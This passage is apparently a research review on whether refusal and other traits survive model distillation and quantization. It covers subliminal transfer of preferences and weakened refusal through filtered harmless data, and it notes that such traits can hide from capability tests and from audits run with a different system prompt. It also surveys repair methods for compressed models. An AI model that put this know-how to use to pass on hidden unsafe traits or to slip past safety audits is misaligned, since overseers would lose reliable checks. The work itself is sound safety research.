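A student can also acquire a trait that appears nowhere in its training text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) described in *Subliminal Learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often named the teacher's favorite.

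Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a starting model, and not when the two had begun from different random weights. A simplified version of their argument shows why this could matter. Suppose the shared starting weights are θ, and the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If a student starts at θ and takes one small training step toward the teacher's outputs, measured by squared error, its weights change by

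Δ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are. Training on lists of numbers can therefore move it toward a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the product is no longer a square and the step can move the student toward the teacher's change or away from it. The calculation covers only one small step, and moving toward the teacher overall doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up any particular trait. The calculation also applies only loosely when the teacher's trait comes from a prompt rather than training.

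Later experiments suggest that a shared starting model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models whose starting weights and order of pretraining text they could vary separately. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The middle column shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control. The last column gives the typical increase in those cases, in percentage points.

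| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even these figures may overstate transfer in practice, because the strongest cases between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

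When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, sharing a starting model did not consistently strengthen the transfer of traits. Tang and colleagues had the students write ordinary text and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and a few hundred texts produced about 90 percent of the effect of 20,000. The preference is less hidden with this method, because the teacher's probabilities include a value for the word "bear" even where no animal appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer. When developers match probabilities, then, using a different starting model or filtering the text may not protect the student.

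Nief and colleagues argue that the number-list effect is a fragile product of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest rank gave the strongest transfer. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, but LoRA makes it much easier when data are limited.

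Nief and colleagues also found that an inherited trait can depend on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. They used a student's usual system prompt while training it on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with that prompt and 12.9 percent without it, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent. A safety auditor who uses a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

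Most of this work concerns favorite animals, and more complex attitudes may not transfer as easily. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that prompting the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that transfer failed for a statement such as "AI is superior to humans". Feng and colleagues suggest that traits transfer best when they correspond to simple changes in the student. Weakened refusal might be such a trait, because a single direction largely controls refusal in many chat models.

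### How much weakened refusal reaches the student

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this directly. They weakened refusal in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models by altering the models' activations, at five increasing strengths. Each altered teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same chat model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts, which accounts for any refusal lost to further training itself. The researchers defined the transfer ratio as

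transfer ratio = (student's attack rate − control student's) / (altered teacher's attack rate − original teacher's)

A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's weakness reached the student, and 1 means all of it did. The table gives attack success on 100 JailbreakBench prompts, judged by GPT-4.1. It omits the mildest alteration, which changed the teachers too little for a meaningful ratio.

| Alteration | Llama teacher | Llama student | Ratio | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio |
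|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

In the most extreme case, a Qwen student trained only on harmless prompts complied with 60 of 100 harmful ones, compared with 6 for the control. With only 100 prompts, the exact rate is uncertain, but the student's 95 percent confidence interval (50 to 69 percent) is far above the control's.

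König and colleagues describe a sharp threshold in Llama, below which the student resists the teacher's influence. But the teacher's attack rate also jumps at that point, from 45 to 94 percent, and they tested no settings in between, so a gradual increase would fit the data equally well. There is stronger evidence that Llama and Qwen differ, since Llama's student absorbed almost nothing from a teacher with a 45 percent attack rate, while Qwen's absorbed about a third of the change from a teacher at 59 percent. At the strongest setting, 19 percent of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate, so the ratio of 0.32 measured there is less reliable than the 0.25 from the setting before.

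The prompts were harmless, but the answers may have contained visible signs of the teacher's weakened refusal. The teacher might have given fewer warnings, or answered innocent questions that the original model treated with suspicion. A student could learn a more compliant style directly from such answers, without any subliminal transfer. König and colleagues also point out that they ran no comparison with activations altered in a random direction, which would show whether the effect depended on weakening refusal specifically. They trained all of their students with LoRA, which Feng and colleagues' results suggest could produce stronger transfer than full training on the same small dataset.

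*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports similar transfer in agents, models that act by using software tools. After distillation on filtered data, unsafe behavior rose by 34.3 points in one setting. In another, where the agents' tool calls were executed, it was 20.0 points higher than in a control matched for format, with large differences between training runs. One student scored 65.7 percent on MMLU (baseline 68.4) and 73.2 percent on GSM8K (baseline 70.4). Because its measured abilities hardly changed, capability tests would not have revealed the unsafe behavior. A teacher conditioned to misbehave only in response to a trigger did not pass on that behavior, but the researchers had instilled it only weakly.

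### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

The effects of distillation are harder to isolate in released models because their developers change several things at once. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs.

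Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, tested the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1,260 automatically generated prompts. They judged 12 percent of its replies unsafe, compared with 1.2 percent for a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini. This difference between two products is weak evidence about the effect of distillation. Measuring that effect would require comparing the student with the Llama model it started from, which might have scored better, worse or the same.

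*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists an instruct model, one already trained to follow instructions and usually to refuse harmful ones, as the origin of each of the six distilled R1 models. DeepSeek's own model card lists an instruct model only for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and base models for the other five. If the model card is right, comparing those five with instruct models would wrongly suggest that distillation removed safety training they never had. Only the 70-billion-parameter model could have lost refusals it had before distillation. For the other five, the question is how much refusal they learned from R1.

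At least three features of the training could make such a student less safe. Further training of any kind can erode refusal, as it did in Budathoki and colleagues' students. Learning to reason at length may encourage a model to work on a harmful request as it would on any other problem. And the training set may include too few refusals to teach or maintain them. To separate these, researchers would have to train several copies of one instruct model on the same problems:

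| Training text | What a comparison with the row above would measure |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – |
| R1's final answers only | Further training on the teacher's text |
| R1's reasoning and answers | Learning to reason at length |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | The omission of safety data |

A copy trained on human-written answers would also show whether the effect came from R1 in particular or would have followed training on any text. Without such comparisons, a high rate of unsafe replies from a distilled R1 model could come from any of the three causes, or from R1 being a less cautious teacher. A safety score alone also doesn't show whether the students inherited R1's reasoning more completely than its values. Testing that would require measuring how much of each they retained relative to R1, with the same starting model as the baseline.

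### Claims about unauthorized distillation

Some AI developers claim that models distilled from theirs without permission lack the original's safeguards. The controlled experiments make this plausible. An outsider can often obtain only a commercial model's text and is likely to choose prompts that bring out its skills, so few refusals would be in the training data. If the student already had safety training, further training on harmless examples could weaken its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that even deliberately collecting a teacher's safe replies may not help.

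The claim that distillation removed safeguards is harder to establish for a particular model. A student built on a base model may lack safeguards because nobody added any. König and colleagues showed that a student can pick up weakened refusal from harmless answers, but their students all started with safety training, so they didn't test whether a base model could learn strong refusal the same way. A developer making the claim would need to show that the student learned from the developer's model, and then compare the teacher, the student and the student's starting model on the same harmful requests. The developer would also need to publish the capability scores, because a student that learned little of the teacher's skill poses a different risk from one that learned most of it.

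## Repair experiments and what they show about the cause

A compressed model may refuse less because it has too little capacity left to represent refusal, or because the compression method wasn't designed to preserve it. Repair experiments can help distinguish these explanations. If a 4-bit model refuses normally again after a repair that keeps it at 4 bits, it had enough capacity for refusal, so something else caused the loss. A failed repair is harder to interpret, because either the model lacks the capacity or the repair method is poor.

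A successful repair doesn't prove that the compression method caused the safety loss. The repair may have taught the model to refuse from scratch, or made it refuse almost everything, and either would lower the attack success rate. A useful control is to apply the same repair to the uncompressed original. If that model also starts refusing more, at least part of the gain comes from new safety training.

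### Training a build to prefer the original's replies

Q-resafe, the repair method of Chen and colleagues, has the original model and the quantized build answer the same prompts. It treats the original's reply as the preferred one and the build's as the rejected one. It then trains the build with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training chat models on pairs of replies. The loss for one pair is

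L = −log σ( β · log[Q(preferred) / Q₀(preferred)] − β · log[Q(rejected) / Q₀(rejected)] )

Here Q₀ is a reply's probability under the build before the repair, and Q is its probability under the build being trained. β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable than it was before the repair and the rejected reply becomes less probable.

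To limit side effects, Q-resafe changes only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. It scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero, and by default it updates the top 60 percent. The correction is a LoRA matrix rounded to the quantized model's precision. The table shows how the results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat varied with the share of weights updated. The original model had an attack success rate of 0.3 percent and an MT-Bench score of 6.65.

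| Weights updated | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 |

These results are good evidence that a 4-bit model is capable of refusal, but weaker evidence about why the refusal disappeared. The starting rate of 42.2 percent matches that of the QLoRA build. That build had almost the same rate at 8 bits, so further training probably did most of the damage. The repair also seems to have done more than restore the original model, since the MT-Bench score rose above the original's. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the repaired build scored 69.7 and the original 71.4.

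Selecting weights saved time but didn't improve safety. Ordinary DPO on a QLoRA build gave the same attack success rate as Q-resafe, 2.4 percent, but took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2. Supervised training, which imitates the preferred replies without contrasting them with rejected ones, left the rate at 26.9 percent. The contrast between the two models' replies therefore seems to matter more than the choice of weights.

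Chen and colleagues repaired the AWQ model differently, without training. They kept the selected weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. At the sampling setting where AWQ did worst, attack success fell from 42.4 to 25.0 percent, nearly matching the original model's 25.1 percent. But if they kept the default 60 percent of weights at 16 bits, the repaired model averaged 11.2 bits per weight (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4), so the result can't show whether a 4-bit model could resist attacks as well as the original.

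### Changing the quantization objective

A cleaner test would hold the precision and the calibration text fixed and change only what the quantizer tries to preserve. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, ran such a test with 4-bit weights and activations. (PTQ is post-training quantization, which compresses a finished model without retraining it.) They built on a method that multiplies each layer's weights W by a matrix T and its inputs X by the inverse of T:

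WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

The two matrices cancel at full precision, like the paired factors in AWQ. Learning T changes only the rounding errors in the quantized model, so it can't add safety training in the usual sense.

Standard methods choose T to keep the build's output close to the original's. Wee and colleagues also push the build away from the base model, the version that existed before chat and safety training:

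L = KL(aligned ‖ build) − α · KL(base ‖ build)

They compute the first term over the 500 tokens to which the aligned model assigns the highest probability, and the second over the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and base models. They set α to 0.75.

Suppose that after a harmful request the aligned model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.2, and that only one other token is possible. The loss then depends on the build as follows:

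| Build's probability of refusing | KL from aligned model | KL from base model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.91 | −1.41 |

The loss is lower at 0.95 than at 0.90, so it favors a build that refuses more readily than the aligned model did. Wee and colleagues state that with α at 1 and the whole vocabulary included, the loss is lowest when the build matches the aligned model exactly. The same example contradicts this, because the loss still falls with α at 1, from −1.36 to −1.89. In their experiments, perplexity rose to about 69,000 with that version of the loss but stayed at 8.43 with the version limited to 500 tokens.

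They compared four objectives on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same quantization framework and the same 128 passages of Wikipedia text:

| Objective | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit original) | 7.23 | 68.25 | 62.6 |
| Squared error | 8.37 | 62.21 | 57.2 |
| KL, whole vocabulary | 8.28 | 62.33 | 58.0 |
| KL, 500 likeliest tokens | 8.29 | 62.78 | 57.5 |
| Contrastive loss | 8.41 | 62.73 | 60.1 |

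Matching the 500 most likely tokens alone lost 5.1 points on SafetyBench. The contrastive loss recovered 2.6 of those points and left MMLU unchanged. Two badly broken builds scored about 37 on SafetyBench. Measured above that floor, the 4-bit model kept 90 percent of the original's score with the contrastive loss, up from 80 percent, compared with 87 percent for MMLU under both objectives. Among the repairs, this is the best evidence that an ordinary objective loses something a 4-bit model could have kept. It also shows that a build can score better on a safety test without refusals in its calibration text.

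The effect is modest, however. An α of 0.75 did best on the same test that supplies the main result, and the four other values scored between 58.1 and 59.0. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, the contrastive loss beat the best standard method by only 0.8 and 0.3 points. The Llama-2 build scored 49.7, close to the original's 50.0, but it scored higher than the original on offensiveness (58.6 against 48.2) and lower on ethics (43.3 against 47.9).

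SafetyBench is also a poor measure of refusal, since Kharinaev and colleagues found that deliberately removing a model's refusals did not change its SafetyBench score. Wee and colleagues measured refusal directly on Qwen2-7B with AdvBench, and report that their quantized version resisted harmful requests better than the other quantized versions.

Experiments that changed the calibration text but kept the same pruning objective gave mixed results. Calibrating on refusals helped Chhabra and Khalili's pruned models resist an attack string, but calibrating on text about true and false claims hardly helped Fu and colleagues' truth probes.

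### Restoring refusal lost in fine-tuning

Quantization can also repair damage caused by fine-tuning. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) weakened chat models' refusals by fine-tuning the models on ordinary instructions mixed with malicious examples, then tried to restore the refusals while quantizing the models to 8 bits.

They first trained a linear probe for each layer of the aligned model as it was before fine-tuning, using 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts split between training and testing. The probe scores an activation h as w·h + b, and a positive score classifies the prompt as harmful. The probes classified over 90 percent of test prompts correctly at every layer.

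They then used the probes to adjust the quantizer on the fine-tuned model. The adjustable settings were SmoothQuant's scales and the limits beyond which the quantizer clips large weights. With hats marking quantized values, the loss depended on the kind of prompt:

- harmless prompts: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²
- harmful prompts: λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

For harmless prompts, the loss keeps each layer's output close to what it was. For harmful prompts, it pushes the activations toward the harmful side of the probe. Ignoring the constant λ, a harmful prompt with a probe score of −2 adds 2.13 to the loss, and one with a score of +2 adds 0.13.

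The table shows the results when 10 percent of the fine-tuning examples were malicious. It reports harmful replies as the share of AdvBench prompts that received one.

| Model | Harmful replies, fine-tuned | Harmful replies, repaired | MMLU, fine-tuned | MMLU, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3 | 72.8 |

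Fine-tuning caused the loss of refusal in this experiment, so the results can't explain why quantization weakens refusal. They do show that a quantizer's settings can greatly change refusal while barely affecting knowledge. Ordinary 8-bit rounding has little effect on refusal in most studies, so the learned settings probably changed the weights more than ordinary rounding would, perhaps through clipping.

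The repair was weaker at 4 bits. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the repaired Llama gave harmful replies to 13.6 percent of prompts and scored 45.4 on MMLU. With both at 4 bits, harmful replies fell to 2.9 percent, but MMLU fell to 28.4, close to the 25 expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues say this low harmful rate is meaningless because the model had become incoherent. The same thing happened at 8 bits when they calibrated only on harmful prompts, without also preserving the harmless activations.

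### Strengthening refusal before compression

Developers could also make refusal sturdier before anyone compresses the model. *Aligned but Fragile* starts with 100 steps of ordinary safety training on 800 examples. It then adds 10 steps of zeroth-order optimization, which uses only values of the loss and not its derivatives. Each step draws a random direction v, measures the safety loss f at two slightly disturbed copies of the weights θ, and estimates the slope between them:

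g = v · [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β)

β here sets the size of the disturbance. If the loss is 0.52 on one side and 0.48 on the other, the weights move toward the side with 0.48. On average, this lowers the loss across a neighborhood of nearby weights and not just at one point, which should help when rounding later moves the weights. The paper proves that one such step reduces sensitivity to noise, but the proof assumes that ordinary training has already reached a point where the gradient is zero. A run of 100 steps may not get there.

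The zeroth-order steps can update every layer or only a few. To choose these layers, the researchers disturbed one layer at a time with noise and with quantization, and picked the ones where this raised the safety loss most. The table shows attack success on HarmBench for Llama-3-8B, in percent.

| Version tested | Original | After safety training | Plus zeroth-order, all layers | Plus zeroth-order, four layers |
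|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 10.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Random weight noise | 16.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training. The zeroth-order steps on all layers had no effect under weight noise, and their apparent benefit with 4-bit weights could be luck. The 4-bit rate was 11.3 percent when the researchers chose four layers by SNIP, a pruning score like the one in Q-resafe, and 13.7 percent when they used Wanda's score, which was worse than with no zeroth-order steps. The steps changed the model so little that its 16-bit perplexity moved only from 9.4069 to 9.4067 when they covered all layers. Such small changes can still make some weights round to different values, and Kaya's experiments showed that different rounding errors of the same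 size can shift refusal by several points.

This study also tested the uncompressed model before and after safety training, a control that the other repair experiments lack. In Llama, training lowered attack success by 4.0 points at 16 bits and by 12.0 points with 4-bit weights. About 8 points of the 4-bit improvement therefore came from quantization doing less damage, and the rest came from the new safety training. In Qwen2-7B, 4-bit weights hadn't increased attack success before this training. Training lowered it from 29.7 to 11.0 percent at 16 bits and from 27.7 to 8.7 percent at 4 bits, so the whole improvement came from the new safety training.

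Safety training made the 4-bit Llama model safer but lowered its average accuracy on 11 general tasks from 65.3 to 62.7 percent.

### Over-refusal, unfamiliar prompts and 2 bits

None of the four studies tested over-refusal, a serious gap because some of the methods could plausibly increase it. The contrastive loss favors overshooting the aligned model, and Q-realign calibrates on three harmful prompts for every harmless one. Q-resafe may be less risky because its preferred replies come from the original model and should include that model's helpful answers. MMLU and MT-Bench would not reveal the problem, since they contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. Running XSTest before and after each repair would be an easy way to check.

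The repairs worked on prompts that differed from their calibration data. Tan and colleagues calibrated on the BeaverTails dataset and tested on AdvBench. Wee and colleagues calibrated only on Wikipedia text. Chen and colleagues describe the training data for their main 4-bit result as ordinary conversations, but their appendix links the same experiment to a dataset with some harmful examples. It is less clear whether the repairs would hold against disguised requests, because most of the refusal tests used plain ones.

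Only Chen and colleagues tried to repair weights quantized to 2 bits. After repair with Q-resafe, the attack success rate was 1.8 percent at 4 bits, 5.9 percent at 3 and 12.4 percent at 2, which was far below the 2-bit rate of any method without the repair. The rise from 4 bits to 2 could mean that the model was starting to run out of capacity, but they report no capability scores at 2 bits, and the 2-bit model may have been too damaged to give useful answers at all.

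Any safety score can be meaningless if the model is broken. In *Aligned but Fragile*, the original Qwen2-7B had a perplexity of about 3,200 with weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. Its attack success rate was 0 percent according to HarmBench's classifier, 72 percent according to Llama Guard and 100 percent by phrase search.

Finer quantization scales restored nearly all the refusals that Gemma-2-9B lost when its attention cache was quantized to 2 bits, but the model's weights were still at 16 bits. No one has tested whether a model with 2-bit weights can keep both its refusals and its usefulness.
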